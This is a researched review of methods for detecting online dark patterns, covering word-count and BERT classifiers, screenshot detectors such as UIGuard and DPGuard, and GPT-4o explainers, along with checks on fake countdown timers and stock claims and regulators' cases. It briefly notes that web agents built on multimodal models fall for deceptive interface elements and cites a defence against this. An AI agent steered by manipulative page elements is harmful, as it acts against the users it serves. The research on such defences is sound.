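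A classifier also needs examples of harmless text, so the researchers went back to the same shops, cut the pages into segments and removed any text already on the list of dark patterns. They checked by hand that the remaining 14,208 texts were harmless, then drew 1,178 at random to match the number of dark ones. Their published examples include "In Stock only 3 left" and "No thanks. I don't like free things" for dark text, and "International Shipping Policy" and "Clothes, Shoes & Accessories" for harmless text.

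Yada and colleagues then compared simple models that used bags of words with pretrained language models such as BERT and RoBERTa. The pretrained models had already learned general patterns of English from a large body of text and needed only fine-tuning, which is further training on the labelled examples. The simple models classified 95.4% to 96.2% of texts correctly. The large version of RoBERTa did best, at 97.5%, with a precision of 98.4% and a recall of 96.7%, but another language model did worse than all the simple ones.

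Counting words is therefore nearly enough to classify the texts in this data set. The gap between the best simple model and the best language model is about 31 texts out of 2,356. Dark patterns probably have very distinctive wording, and the harmless examples are probably too easy. A shipping policy, for example, is easy to tell apart from a dark pattern. A true low-stock message would be hard to tell apart from a false one, but both have the same label, so the models don't have to distinguish them. Removing exact duplicates may also have left near-duplicates, such as two messages that differ only in a number, and a model trained on one could easily classify the other.

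The bigger problem is that half of the examples are dark patterns, whereas almost no text on real pages is. RoBERTa's precision and recall on this balanced set imply that it flagged about 1.6% of the harmless texts. At the same error rates, it would raise about 20,000 false alarms on the 1.3 million distinct segments from the 2019 crawl while finding about 1,140 of the 1,178 dark patterns, so only about one alarm in twenty would be correct. This estimate is rough because the real pages differ from the test set. Such a tool would still save an analyst a great deal of reading, but it would be wrong too often to be used to accuse shops automatically.

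Scores have hardly changed since. *Why is the User Interface a Dark Pattern?* used the same 2,356 texts, and the smaller version of BERT classified 95.8% of them correctly, compared with 97.2% in the 2022 tests. That difference between two runs of one model is as large as the gap between the best language model and the best word counter. *Detecting Deceptive Dark Patterns in E-commerce Platforms* (2024) tested BERT on a harder task, sorting text into seven categories of dark pattern plus an eighth for harmless text, and reported 96% accuracy. In *Detecting dark patterns in shopping websites* (2025), which combines a classifier with a browser extension, BERT reached 97%, and two older kinds of model reached 95.4% and 95.8%. The tests differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but another point of accuracy on data of this kind would be weak evidence of how well a detector works on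 the open web.

Data sets that cover more types of dark patterns would be more useful, because fine-tuning can't teach a model to recognize a type that has no examples. *A Comprehensive Study on Dark Patterns* (2024) found that four data sets, with 5,561 examples in total, covered only 30 types, or 44% of those it had catalogued.

### Language models as writers and readers

One response to the shortage of examples is to have a language model write more. Kocyigit, Liga and Lenzini (2025), in *Augmenting Dark Patterns Text Data by Leveraging Large Language Models*, paired a model that generates new dark pattern texts with a second model that acts as a controller. They report that, starting from a few examples in the prompt, this method produced texts that kept the characteristics and diversity of the originals. They then used the texts to fine-tune other models with low-rank adaptation, which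 saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters. Koçyiğit's doctoral thesis, *Mitigating Deceptive Design* (2026), which includes this work, reports that the fine-tuned models became better at detecting dark patterns.

Generated text could help most with rare types of dark pattern. The 2019 crawl found nine trick questions, too few to train on, and a language model can easily produce hundreds. But the generated examples are modeled on the real ones, so they have the same gaps. If all nine real examples came from English-language checkouts, the generated ones will probably resemble those checkouts.

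*DECEPTICON* used a language model to help find real pages with dark patterns for testing AI agents. A crawler started from sites on the 2019 list and followed links up to three steps away. A classifier based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then picked out pages likely to contain dark patterns, and people checked those pages. This automatic step replaces the skimming of 10,277 clusters. The human check removes false alarms, but it doesn't show how many dark patterns were on pages the model did not select, so this method is better for building a test set than for estimating how common dark patterns are.

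*Harmful Terms and Where to Find Them* (Tsai, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025), the closest successor to the 2019 pipeline, searched shops' terms and conditions for clauses that could cost customers money. In one example, a site offered a free fitness tracker, but its terms enrolled every buyer in an $86-a-month app subscription that the payment page did not mention. The 2019 crawler recorded product, cart and checkout pages, so that pipeline would have missed the subscription unless an analyst also read the terms.

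The steps resemble those of the earlier study, with OpenAI's GPT-4o doing much of the work:

1. GPT-4o decided which of about 107,000 websites were shops from their addresses and screenshots. In a test on 500 sites it was right 92% of the time, slightly below the 94% that Webshrinker had scored in 2019.
2. A crawler collected 1.9 million terms from the 8,979 English-language shops where it found a terms page.
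3. GPT-4o marked the financial terms, and a clustering algorithm grouped them by meaning.
4. GPT-4o assigned samples from each cluster to topics or proposed new ones, and the researchers reviewed its proposals.
5. The team repeated the process on the financial terms alone, this time looking for unfavourable ones.

Tsai and colleagues say that this greatly reduces the manual work of the 2019 study, although people still shaped the list of topics. The second round also makes rare terms easier to find, because the model judges only financial terms and not the many harmless clauses about copyright or acceptable use. The process produced a taxonomy of 22 types of unfavourable term. The team then fine-tuned GPT-4o to detect these terms, and it reached an F1 score of 94.6% and wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless terms in an annotated test set. More than 40% of the shops had at least one unfavourable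 term, and less popular shops had them more often. The dark patterns in the 2019 crawl were more common on popular sites, so a regulator who checked only the best-known shops would find many countdown timers but miss many unfavourable terms.

### Where the wording is enough

Confirmshaming suits text classifiers because the wording of a button such as "No thanks, I like paying full price" shames the customer whatever the button's colour or size. A classifier still needs the whole sentence, because if it relied on the opening "No thanks, I", it might also flag a harmless refusal such as "No thanks, I already have an account".

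Trick questions are harder to classify from their text. Mathur and colleagues decided whether to count an opt-out box by whether the marketing or the opt-out came first, and the two versions can use almost the same words. A bag-of-words model ignores word order, so it cannot tell them apart. A language model can, if it has enough examples to learn from.

For other types, the text is the same whether or not the design is a dark pattern. The crawl found that a florist, Avas Flowers, added a $3.99 greeting card to a customer's cart without being asked. The cart would show the same text if the customer had chosen the card. Another florist, 1-800-Flowers, selected the largest bouquet by default, but the names and prices on the page would be the same if the smallest were selected. A skincare shop made its subscription more prominent than the one-off purchase through its layout.

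The team found the 25 cases of visual interference in the 2019 data partly by luck, because it had left style out of the clustering and noticed these designs only when their text caught an analyst's attention for another reason. It could easily have missed a shop that greyed out a plainly worded option to decline.

These cases also cause problems as training data. The greyed-out refusal at Greenfingers appears in the data as "No I'd rather not hear about exclusive offers", labelled "visual interference". Koçyiğit points out that only a separate note records that the option was grey. The 2022 data set kept only the text, so the refusal would count as a dark pattern whatever its colour. A model trained on it learns to associate polite refusals like this one with dark patterns.

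The crawler had saved style and colour. Mathur and colleagues suggested that later research could add these to the clustering as a starting point for finding designs that work through their appearance.

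## Detecting dark patterns in screenshots

A screenshot keeps the style and colour that text classifiers discard. It also helps in large surveys because, as *Automatically Detecting Online Deceptive Patterns* (2024) notes, a page's appearance changes much less than its code, which differs between websites and even between visits to the same site.

A screenshot contains only pixels, so a program has to work out where the buttons are, what the text says and which boxes are ticked before it can apply any definition of a dark pattern. In 2023, two research teams published systems that did this in separate steps and then applied hand-written rules. Later teams have used language models for much of this work.

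### Computer vision with hand-written rules

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Tricks*, built UIGuard, a detector for Android apps. It takes a single screenshot and collects the facts that its rules need:

1. A neural network draws a box around each button, image, checkbox and other component.
2. A text-recognition program reads the words, and UIGuard attaches each line to the box it overlaps.
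3. Two smaller networks name the icons, such as a star or a closing cross, and decide whether each checkbox or switch is on.
4. An image search looks for the small triangle that many advertising networks put on their adverts.
5. UIGuard takes the most common colour in each box as the background, and the colour furthest from it as the text.
6. A clustering algorithm groups buttons and text of similar type, size and position.

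The rules then check for combinations of these facts. They detect a request for a rating when star icons appear with a phrase such as "if you enjoy" followed by "rate". They detect preselection when a ticked box appears with wording about agreeing to terms or a privacy policy. They detect false hierarchy, in which one option stands out more than an equal alternative, when a group of buttons has very different colours and one button contains words such as "skip", "later" or "no thanks". Those words are a rough guide to which option the company would rather people didn't choose.

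To test UIGuard, two of the researchers independently labelled 6,352 screens from 1,023 apps. They agreed with a kappa of 0.97 on whether a screen had a dark pattern and 0.89 on the pattern's type. They found 1,660 dark patterns of 14 types on 1,353 of the screens. UIGuard had a precision of 82% and a recall of 77%, and it wrongly flagged 192 of the 4,999 screens without dark patterns.

These averages depend heavily on one easy type. Small close buttons, which can be detected mostly by measuring an icon, made up 41% of the dark patterns, and UIGuard's F1 score on them was 0.97. It scored 0.53 on false hierarchy and 0.33 on disguised adverts, which look like ordinary content. Some of the false alarms came from rules that left out part of a definition. For example, nagging by definition interrupts the user, but UIGuard also flagged a line on a settings page that invited people to rate the app.

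The researchers also switched off parts of UIGuard to measure what each contributed. It found 6% of interface interference cases using text alone and 77% with every step switched on. Searching for the advertising triangle produced the largest single gain, raising the overall F1 score from 0.53 to 0.79, so UIGuard would probably be much weaker on services that don't carry adverts.

*AidUI* (Mansur, Salma and colleagues, 2023), built for both websites and apps, weighs several clues instead of requiring a fixed combination. It looks for six kinds of icon and matches the text against sentence templates such as "only [number] in stock". It then compares each text segment with its neighbours. For brightness, a segment counts as dark if at least 65% of its pixels are in the darker half of the scale, and as bright if at least 65% are in the lighter half. A segment gets one point each for matching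 a template, having a neighbour that matches, contrasting with a neighbour in brightness, and differing from one in size. AidUI adds the icon evidence at a weight of 20% and reports at most two types of dark pattern per screen.

Mansur and colleagues illustrate the size comparison with the seat selection page of the airline Jetstar, where "Continue" was far larger than "skip seat selection". Passengers who missed the smaller option could pay for a seat when the airline would have assigned them one for free.

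AidUI's average F1 score on 501 screenshots was 0.65. It did best on the types that a text classifier could already handle, averaging about 0.82 on five kinds of message, including low-stock and activity messages. It scored only 0.50 on size and colour tricks like Jetstar's and 0.41 on disguised adverts. It also wrongly flagged about 14% of the harmless screenshots, a much higher rate than UIGuard's in its own test.

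Both systems can use only what one screen shows. A ticked box looks the same whether the app or the user ticked it, so Chen, Sun and colleagues treat a preselection alarm as a warning that the user can switch off. The rules also cover only the wording their writers anticipated. Mansur and colleagues attribute some of AidUI's misses to phrases outside its templates, and someone must write more rules for each new phrase or type of dark pattern.

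### Replacing parts of the pipeline

Later work improved individual steps. *From Exploration to Revelation* (2024), whose team overlaps with UIGuard's, criticises earlier detectors for handling only static designs and for relying on people to explore each app. AutoBot, the system in *Automatically Detecting Online Deceptive Patterns*, replaces the rules with a language model. A vision program first turns the screenshot into a written list of elements and their features, and the language model then uses the list to assign elements a type from a taxonomy. Because the language model never receives the image, it cannot identify a button that the vision program missed.

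The newest work on finding interface components is *Building UI/UX Dataset for Dark Pattern Detection* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, December 2025). The researchers collected 4,066 screenshots from 194 services, mostly ones popular in South Korea, and drew boxes around five kinds of component: buttons, checkboxes, input fields, pop-ups and QR codes. They then trained YOLOv12x, a fast object detector, to find these components. It reached a mean average precision of 92.8%, averaged over the five kinds. A predicted box counted as correct if the area it shared with the human-drawn box was at least half the total area the two boxes covered.

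Jang and colleagues present the 92.8% as accuracy in detecting dark pattern elements, but the labels record only what kind of component each box contains. A tiny grey "Cancel" button and a large, clear one both count as "button", so a program still has to decide whether either is manipulative. The system does offer a better first step for a tool like UIGuard, whose component finder had an F1 score of 0.58. YOLOv12x's precision and recall give an F1 score of about 0.91, though some of the difference arises because UIGuard's finder had to distinguish 15 kinds of component on different screens. YOLOv12x also processes about 40 images a second, which is fast enough to check pages while somebody browses.

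### Multimodal language models as detectors

A multimodal language model, which accepts both images and text, can do most of these steps at once. The researcher sends it a screenshot with a prompt that sets the task, defines each type of dark pattern and specifies the answer format. The model returns text, such as a list of types or a yes or no with reasons. The researcher then scores the answers against human labels, as with any other detector. Adding a type only requires adding its definition to the prompt.

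Shi, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *50 Shades of Deceptive Patterns*, tested this approach with a system called DPGuard. They assembled 6,725 screenshots, most from existing collections such as UIGuard's and AidUI's, including 1,666 newer ones. They report 10,421 "instances", but this includes 3,377 screenshots with no dark pattern, each counted once. The other 3,348 screenshots contain 7,044 dark patterns of 21 types.

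DPGuard works in two stages. First, ResNet101, an image classifier that the team fine-tuned on the labelled screenshots, checks whether a screenshot contains any dark pattern. Only the screenshots it flags go to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, which identifies the types. This keeps the cost down, but any dark pattern the classifier misses never reaches GPT-4o.

The classifier is better than GPT-4o at deciding whether a screenshot contains a dark pattern. In a held-out test, it caught 88% of the screenshots with dark patterns and correctly passed 87% of the harmless ones. GPT-4o caught 80% and passed 75% on the same question. UIGuard passed only 59% of the harmless ones, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier test, where it wrongly flagged 192 in total. Shi and colleagues took 2,757 of their 3,377 harmless screenshots from the collection used in that earlier test, so they probably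 ran or scored UIGuard differently from its developers.

The team also automated prompt writing. They began with a single sentence asking GPT-4o to detect any deceptive pattern, and background text defining each type. In each round, GPT-4o rewrote the best prompt so far by paraphrasing it, adding instructions such as checking the colours, or deleting instructions that might mislead. The program discarded any version that differed too much in meaning from the original, tested the others on 100 screenshots and kept the best. After 25 rounds, the prompt was a page long, with a line on each of the 21 types and further checks on colour, visibility and button design.

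### How DPGuard compares with the earlier tools

Shi and colleagues report DPGuard's F1 score as a micro average, which pools every case so that common types of dark pattern dominate, and as a macro average, which gives each type equal weight. Overall, the micro average was 0.66 and the macro average was 0.44. On mobile screenshots, DPGuard's micro average was 0.73, against 0.67 for UIGuard and 0.59 for AidUI. On websites it was 0.50, against 0.32 for AidUI, and the team did not test UIGuard there.

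The scores for individual types vary a great deal. These are the F1 scores on mobile screenshots for some of them, with a dash where a tool does not cover the type:

| Type | Examples | UIGuard | AidUI | DPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised advert | 883 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| Small close button | 747 | 0.94 | – | 0.49 |
| False hierarchy | 559 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.65 |
| Nagging | 409 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
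| Preselection | 356 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Privacy zuckering | 206 | 0.74 | – | 0.41 |
| Pay to avoid adverts | 106 | 0.73 | – | 0.63 |
| Watch adverts to unlock features | 67 | 0.35 | – | 0.00 |
| Hidden costs | 38 | – | – | 0.27 |

Rules do better than GPT-4o when a dark pattern can be identified by a measurement or a stock phrase, such as a tiny close button or an offer to remove adverts. GPT-4o does better on false hierarchy, which requires recognising that two buttons are alternatives and that one is too prominent. Its score of zero on watching adverts to unlock features is surprising, since a rule that searches for "watch ad" would catch many of these cases.

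DPGuard's lead in the averages is less impressive than it looks. The micro average counts "no dark pattern" as a type, which makes up 3,018 of the 7,114 mobile cases. DPGuard's F1 score on this type was 0.98, although the classifier had reached only 0.88 on harmless screenshots in its held-out test. The comparison probably included the screenshots used to train the classifier, because the number of cases matches the whole data set.

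Without the harmless screenshots, and with each type weighted by its number of examples, the published scores average 0.57 for DPGuard and 0.42 for UIGuard. Almost all of this gap comes from disguised adverts. UIGuard's developers counted only adverts that appear within ordinary content, but Shi and colleagues widened the type to include banners at the top and bottom of the screen, which lowered UIGuard's score because it follows the older definition. After also excluding disguised adverts, both systems average 0.49, even when the types UIGuard doesn't cover count as zero. DPGuard's real advantages are that it covers more types and works on websites.

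### The survey of 2,000 apps and websites

Shi and colleagues then ran DPGuard on new screenshots, which they collected with programs that opened 1,000 Android apps released in 2024 and the top 1,000 websites on a public ranking. After filtering, 2,905 images from 770 apps and 9,396 from 765 websites remained. DPGuard found at least one dark pattern in 25.7% of apps and 49.0% of websites. The most common types in apps were nagging, forced enrolment (having to sign up before using a service) and false hierarchy. On websites, they were false hierarchy, hidden information and forced enrolment.

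The percentages are based on totals smaller than 2,000. The website percentage is 375 of the 765 sites that the crawler could open. The app percentage is 246 of 958, but only 770 apps had a usable screenshot after filtering, and 246 is 32% of those. Shi and colleagues drew the apps at random from an archive that has no popularity ranking, although they call the apps popular.

The detector's errors could also change the result considerably. DPGuard flagged 24% of the app screenshots, but if it made errors at the same rates as in its held-out test, only about 14% of all the app screenshots would contain a dark pattern. For websites, the same correction lowers the share from 47% to about 45%. These estimates are rough, because new apps may be harder or easier to judge than the test images.

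By contrast, an earlier manual study cited by Mansur and colleagues found at least one dark pattern in nearly 95% of 240 leading Google Play apps. The researchers recorded ten minutes of use per app, whereas DPGuard had about four screenshots per app, which gave it far less opportunity to find a dark pattern.

The 49.0% figure also depends on the definitions used. Shi and colleagues count a privacy policy behind a hyperlink as hidden information, but most websites present their policies that way. Hidden information was among the most common types on websites, so a narrower definition would probably lower the figure substantially. The survey is therefore better evidence that DPGuard can process thousands of pages than of how many services use dark patterns.

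### DeceptiLens and the reasons for a label

Regulators and designers need to know why a detector flagged an interface. UIGuard puts a red box around each dark pattern and adds an explanation, but because it relies on rules, the explanation can only cite the facts a rule matched. In *DeceptiLens*, Kocyigit, Rossi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write an argument for each verdict and asked experts to judge both the verdicts and the arguments.

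DeceptiLens checks a screenshot for one type of dark pattern at a time, such as "bad defaults". It first searches two academic works, the ontology by Gray and colleagues and the paper by Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar, and adds relevant passages to the prompt for GPT-4o. This technique, retrieval-augmented generation, lets the model work from a source instead of relying on what it learned in training. The prompt also includes an instruction to reason in steps. The answer starts with features that a reader can check, such as switches that are already on, then gives an assessment and a conclusion with a quotation from one of the two works.

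The team tested DeceptiLens on nine labels covering 13 types of dark pattern. Fourteen researchers who had published on dark patterns took part, and three of them judged each screenshot. All three agreed in 71.6% of cases, and overall agreement was 0.57 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people. UIGuard's two labellers reached a much higher kappa of 0.97, probably because they had trained together on shared examples.

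The published percentages fit a total of 74 screenshots, of which 51 had a dark pattern according to most of the experts. A program that always answered "yes" provides a useful comparison:

| Experts' vote | Screenshots | DeceptiLens agreed | Always answering "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 53 | 47 (89%) | 38 (72%) |
| Two to one | 21 | 12 (57%) | 13 (62%) |
| All | 74 | 59 (80%) | 51 (69%) |

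Kocyigit and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 90.54%, which cannot be right because it is higher than the accuracy on either group. The 80% in the table is calculated from their separate figures for the two groups.

DeceptiLens missed only 2 of the 51 dark patterns, but it also flagged 13 of the 23 screenshots that most experts considered harmless. The researchers conclude that its accuracy is comparable to that of human experts, which seems fair for finding dark patterns but not for recognizing harmless designs. The false alarm rate is uncertain with only 23 harmless screenshots, but it looks far too high for use on ordinary pages.

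The experts rated the explanations higher than the verdicts might suggest. On a scale of 1 to 5, the median rating was 5 for clarity and correctness, and 4 for completeness and for whether a reader could verify the explanation. The lowest ratings were a 3 for correctness on "sneak into basket or hidden costs" and a 3 for verifiability on countdown timers. Both patterns are hard to judge from a single screenshot. Each expert rated only five explanations, so the scores for individual pattern types are based on very few answers.

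### Errors peculiar to multimodal language models

When a rule makes a mistake, the reason is usually easy to see, such as a phrase that also appears on a settings page. GPT-4o's mistakes are harder to spot because they come with fluent explanations. The experts who rated DeceptiLens described several kinds of these mistakes in interviews and written comments.

Some explanations described things that were not on the screen. One expert noted that an explanation treated an empty checkbox as ticked. UIGuard can make this mistake too, but it has a separate network for checkboxes, and the team measured that network's accuracy at 94% on components UIGuard had found. A language model gives a single answer for the whole image, so measuring how often it misreads checkboxes requires a separate test.

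In other explanations, the model assumed that the information in a stock message or timer was false, although nothing in the image could establish that. One expert noted that claims about what a design "may make users feel" were so cautious that they might always be true. Such claims don't help a reader tell a dark pattern from an ordinary design. Some answers were also inconsistent, listing features that didn't support the conclusion or details unrelated to the type of dark pattern in question.

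Even with retrieval, some citations were incomplete, and one expert could not tell whether a cited paper existed. Other experts said they trusted an explanation because they recognised the publication. A correct definition quoted from a respected paper may therefore make a verdict more convincing even when the design doesn't fit the definition.

Deceptive visuals may also mislead the models themselves. Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models*, paired misleading charts with faithful ones of the same data and collected 32,000 responses from ten multimodal models. Even advanced models were highly vulnerable, especially to altered axes, misleading colours and unsuitable visual encodings. This weakness is worth testing for in detectors of false hierarchy, which have to notice that colour and size are steering attention. However, reading a chart is a different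 task from judging an interface, and a model that misreads a distorted chart might still recognise the distortion if asked about it. Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Click That*, found that web agents built on multimodal models also fall for deceptive interface elements, and cut their susceptibility by 53.8% with a two-stage defence that includes a detector.

The paired design would work well for interfaces. A researcher could copy a consent screen, change only the colour of the refusal button, and check whether the detector's classification changes. If the detector flags both versions, it has learned to recognise consent screens rather than unequal buttons.

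### Location, prompts and cost

AidUI and UIGuard both mark where a dark pattern appears in a screenshot. Mansur and colleagues report an average overlap of 0.84 between AidUI's boxes and those drawn by people. They define two versions of this measure, and the more generous one gives the maximum score to any predicted box that lies inside the human one. That is reasonable if the aim is to direct a reviewer's attention, but a box around one word could then count as a perfect match for a whole pop-up.

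DPGuard's scores measure only whether GPT-4o identified the right types of dark pattern on a screenshot, not whether it found the right part of the screen. DeceptiLens describes the relevant features in words. A person can often find the element from this description, but a program could not easily use it to highlight the element. A system could use an object detector such as YOLOv12x to supply bounding boxes and a language model to judge them.

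The wording of the prompt has made a modest difference in tests so far. Moving from the one-sentence prompt to the final one raised DPGuard's macro F1 score for naming types from 0.35 to 0.41, and its micro score from 0.50 to 0.53. The gains were not steady from round to round. GPT-4o's output varies, and each round used only 100 screenshots, about five per type, so one different answer could change a type's recall by 20 percentage points. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that more rounds might have found a better prompt. Neither they nor the DeceptiLens team report how often repeating a prompt on the same screenshot gives the same verdict, which an investigator would want to know before relying on either system.

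Commercial models add another source of instability because the provider can change or withdraw them, whereas a research team can keep its own copy of an open model. Koçyiğit's thesis extends the work to open-source multimodal models, testing them with several prompting strategies and comparing them with proprietary ones.

Cost depends mainly on how many times a system queries the language model. DeceptiLens queries it separately for each label, so checking DPGuard's 12,301 survey images for all nine labels would take about 110,000 queries. DPGuard makes at most one query per image, and none for images its classifier clears. UIGuard and the YOLOv12x detector don't query a language model, but people have to label thousands of screens to train them, and someone also has to maintain UIGuard's rules.

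### Whether the models had already seen the test images

A test shows how well a detector will work on new pages only if the detector was not trained on the test images. UIGuard's developers put all the screens from each app in either the training set or the test set, because a network that had seen an app in training could score well by recognising the app's style rather than its dark patterns.

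Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether GPT-4o was trained on the screenshots used to test it. UIGuard and AidUI published their data sets online in 2023, and DPGuard's test images include many from those sets. DeceptiLens took its screenshots from academic papers and websites, where the image often appears next to the name of the dark pattern it illustrates. A model trained on those pages might recall the label instead of working it out from the image.

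One case in the DeceptiLens test is consistent with this. Mathur and colleagues published a screenshot from their 2019 crawl as an example of a dark pattern. The experts judged it harmless, but DeceptiLens agreed with the paper. Recall of the paper would explain this, but so would the system's general tendency to answer "yes", and one screenshot is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Researchers can avoid the problem by testing on interfaces that did not exist when the model was trained. A study hosted by the website Deceptive Patterns used 200 interface images that GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, generated in matched pairs with and without dark patterns, along with 200 human-made screenshots from AidUI's public data set. Only the human-made images could have been in an earlier model's training data. A large gap between a model's scores on the two sets would not prove that it had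 memorized the older images, because generated interfaces may be easier or harder to judge. Screenshots of real services taken after a model's release would be a cleaner test, although people would have to label new ones for each new model.

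## Checking urgency and scarcity claims against what the site does

A screenshot cannot show whether a message such as "Only 3 left" is true. An investigator can work out what the message implies and look for behavior on the site that contradicts it. "Only 3 left" implies that the number falls when someone buys the item and rises only when new stock arrives. "Sale ends in 2 hours" implies that the price will go up in two hours. If the price stays the same, the message was false, and the investigator can conclude this without judging the shop's motives or the customer's state of mind.

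This kind of test can prove a message false but not true. A timer that passes may belong to an honest shop, or to a dishonest one that the investigator didn't watch for long enough.

Mathur and colleagues tested three kinds of message from their 2019 crawl. They checked timers by joining screenshots from visits made every four hours into videos and watching what happened when each timer reached zero. They checked activity messages, such as "35 people added this item to cart", by reading each page's code to see where the names and numbers came from. For low-stock messages, they used the repeat visits to find shops where the number changed, then worked out how those shops produced it.

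| Message | Found in the crawl | Shown to be deceptive | Shops with deceptive ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown timers | 393 | 157 (40%) | 140 |
| Activity messages | 313 | 29 (9%) | 20 |
| Low-stock messages | 632 | 17 (3%) | 17 |

The gap between 40% and 3% is probably due more to the tests than to the shops. Anyone can see whether an offer continues after its timer runs out, but these researchers could catch a false stock number only if it changed and they could trace its source. They excluded every shop whose number stayed the same between visits, reasoning that an unchanging number was unlikely to indicate deception. This also excluded any shop that had typed a fixed "Only 3 left" into its page.

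### One timer, step by step

Under the 2019 rule, a timer is deceptive if the same offer is still available after it expires. The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) applied nearly the same rule in an automated check of thousands of shops, which it announced in June 2023. The ACM also objected when a new timer started with an even better offer.

Suppose a shop has cut the price of a lamp from £80 to £60. At 08:00 on Monday, the crawler records a timer with ten hours left, so the offer should end at 18:00. The timer shows six hours at 12:00 and two hours at 16:00, which matches that deadline. The crawler's visit at 20:00 shows whether the offer has ended.

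| What the crawler finds at 20:00 | 2019 rule | Dutch rule |
|---|---|---|
| Timer shows 22 hours, lamp costs £60 | Deceptive | Prohibited |
| Timer shows zero, lamp costs £60 | Deceptive | Prohibited |
| Timer shows 22 hours, lamp costs £55 | Unclear | Prohibited |
| Timer shows 22 hours, lamp costs £80, a chair is now reduced | Not deceptive | Allowed |
| No timer, lamp costs £80 | Not deceptive | Allowed |

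In the third row, a customer who hurried to buy the lamp for £60 would have saved money by waiting. However, £55 is not strictly "the same offer", so the case is unclear under the 2019 wording but clear under the Dutch wording. The fourth row is harder to judge under either rule if the sale covers hundreds of products and only a few change each day.

Some timers display a different claim, so they need a different test. Mathur and colleagues found cart pages with messages such as "Your cart will expire in 10:00 minutes". To check one, the crawler has to leave a product in the cart for ten minutes and then try to buy it. Other timers count down to a shipping deadline, and these can restart every day without being deceptive because the delivery date moves too.

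Discounts that run for an hour from each visitor's arrival are even harder to check. A crawler that deletes its cookies between visits looks like a new customer every time, so the timer would restart even if the shop withdraws the discount from customers who return after the hour is up. A crawler that keeps its cookies would avoid this false positive.

### What page code can show

Part of a web page's code runs in the visitor's browser, where anyone can read it. This makes some activity messages easy to check, such as a count of people looking at a product. The browser can't detect other visitors on its own, so a true count has to come from a server, and one that the script computes itself is made up.

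Most of the 20 shops with deceptive activity messages used code that generated them at random. Others wrote fixed messages into the page. The second-hand clothes shop ThredUp combined invented names and places with the same list of products, which it always presented as just sold.

Of the 17 shops with deceptive stock numbers, 16 lowered the number on a repeating schedule, and the other picked a new number at random each time the page loaded. The researchers needed both repeat visits and the code to identify the schedules, because a single visit would not have shown them and repeat visits alone could not have ruled out real sales followed by restocking.

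A related check is to change something that should affect a message and see whether the message changes. The crawl found 47 messages about high demand, and 38 of them appeared regardless of which product was on the page or in the cart. The shoe retailer 6pm showed a pop-up saying "You just missed it" for every sold-out product, even those out of stock for days. The researchers also searched for the exact text of customer testimonials elsewhere and found one hockey shop's testimonials on another shop's website, under different customers' names.

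### Companies that supply the messages

The 22 outside suppliers that Mathur and colleagues identified also had code on 7,769 of the million most visited websites. Some sold only activity messages, while 12 also offered other dark patterns, mostly urgency or scarcity messages.

When the researchers could not identify a message's supplier from the recorded traffic, they visited the shop and used a browser tool that pauses the page when its content changes, which helped them find the script responsible. Scanning only home pages would have missed many of these scripts, because many shops load them only on product pages. The supplier Taggstar, for example, had code on 27 of the shops in the crawl, but an existing scan of the home pages of the top million websites found it on only 4.

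Two suppliers openly advertised invented messages. Boost had a web page titled "Fake it till you make it", and the company behind Woocommerce Notification promised that its add-on would "create fake orders of the selected products". Only 11 of the shops used either supplier. More widely used suppliers sold tools that a shop could use honestly or dishonestly, so the investigator has to examine each shop's settings and data as well as the supplier's code.

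E-commerce platforms can act directly against suppliers of fake urgency and scarcity claims. Shopify's *App Store requirements* now bar apps that falsify data to deceive merchants or buyers, such as by showing false purchase notifications. This should reduce the supply of ready-made fakes, but it does not cover code that shops write themselves. In the 2019 crawl, 8 of the 17 shops with deceptive stock numbers used outside code, such as the Shopify add-ons Hurrify and Booster, and the other 9 used their own.

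### What the crawl could not test

Setting aside the activity messages that came from a shop's server left a serious gap, because a shop can hide a random number generator by moving it from the page to the server. An investigator could still run some checks from outside, such as loading the same page in two browsers at once and comparing the numbers, or adding the product to several carts and seeing whether the cart count rises. However, shops may update their counts only every few minutes, so a mismatch would justify further questions but wouldn't prove that the numbers are fake.

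The crawler monitored timers for five days, so it could not check whether an offer ended if its timer started with a week on it. The 157 deceptive timers are therefore probably an undercount. Monitoring for longer would take little computing time, but it would delay the result, and a shop could change the name of its sale in the meantime.

Limited-time messages have no deadline to check. The crawl found 88 of them, including one for a clothing shop's sale that would end "soon". The researchers confirmed that none of the shops gave a deadline anywhere, even in the terms of sale. They classified the messages as hiding information and did not try to determine whether the messages were false.

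### Singapore's cases

A regulator can overcome some of these limits. On 18 May 2026, the Competition and Consumer Commission of Singapore (CCS) published *Three Online Retailers Caught Using False Urgency Tactics and Misleading Claims*, which announced its findings against the three shops. Victor Seah's commentary on the cases, *Regulation alone won't be a silver bullet for 'dark patterns'*, describes how each one depended on a different kind of evidence.

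Boarding Gate's website told shoppers how many people were looking at a product "right now", but CCS found in the source code that the numbers were random. Mathur and colleagues used the same test. The site also displayed how many people had added an item to their carts, and CCS objected that there was no evidence to support the figure. A regulator can treat that lack of evidence as a finding, while a researcher who cannot see the shop's records would have to leave the claim unlabelled.

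The second case involved the mattress retailer Origin Sleep, which advertised "Up to 40% off" in a flash sale that was supposed to last a week in January. The discounts continued for nearly two years under changing names, including a Valentine's Day sale, a Chinese New Year sale and a "3.3 Mega Sale". Five days of monitoring would have missed this because the first sale would still have been running. A longer crawl that tracked sales by name would have recorded each one ending and a new one beginning, so a detector for this practice has to compare prices. Origin Sleep's checkout also had a timer showing how long the shop would reserve the order, but CCS found that it had no effect on whether the shopper could buy.

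In the third case, Light In The Box labelled products "Almost sold out", although it ordered goods after customers bought them and kept little or no stock. CCS found that the shop had applied the labels at random for promotional effect. A product page would not necessarily reveal this, and Seah notes that the public cannot easily find out how a retailer obtains its goods. CCS learned of the case from a European regulator.

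All three companies stopped the practices and gave CCS formal undertakings. One had argued that its design came from a template bought from an overseas vendor, but CCS held that a business is responsible for its website regardless of who designed it. ACM takes the same position in the Netherlands and found that shop owners there tend to assume their web designers follow the rules.

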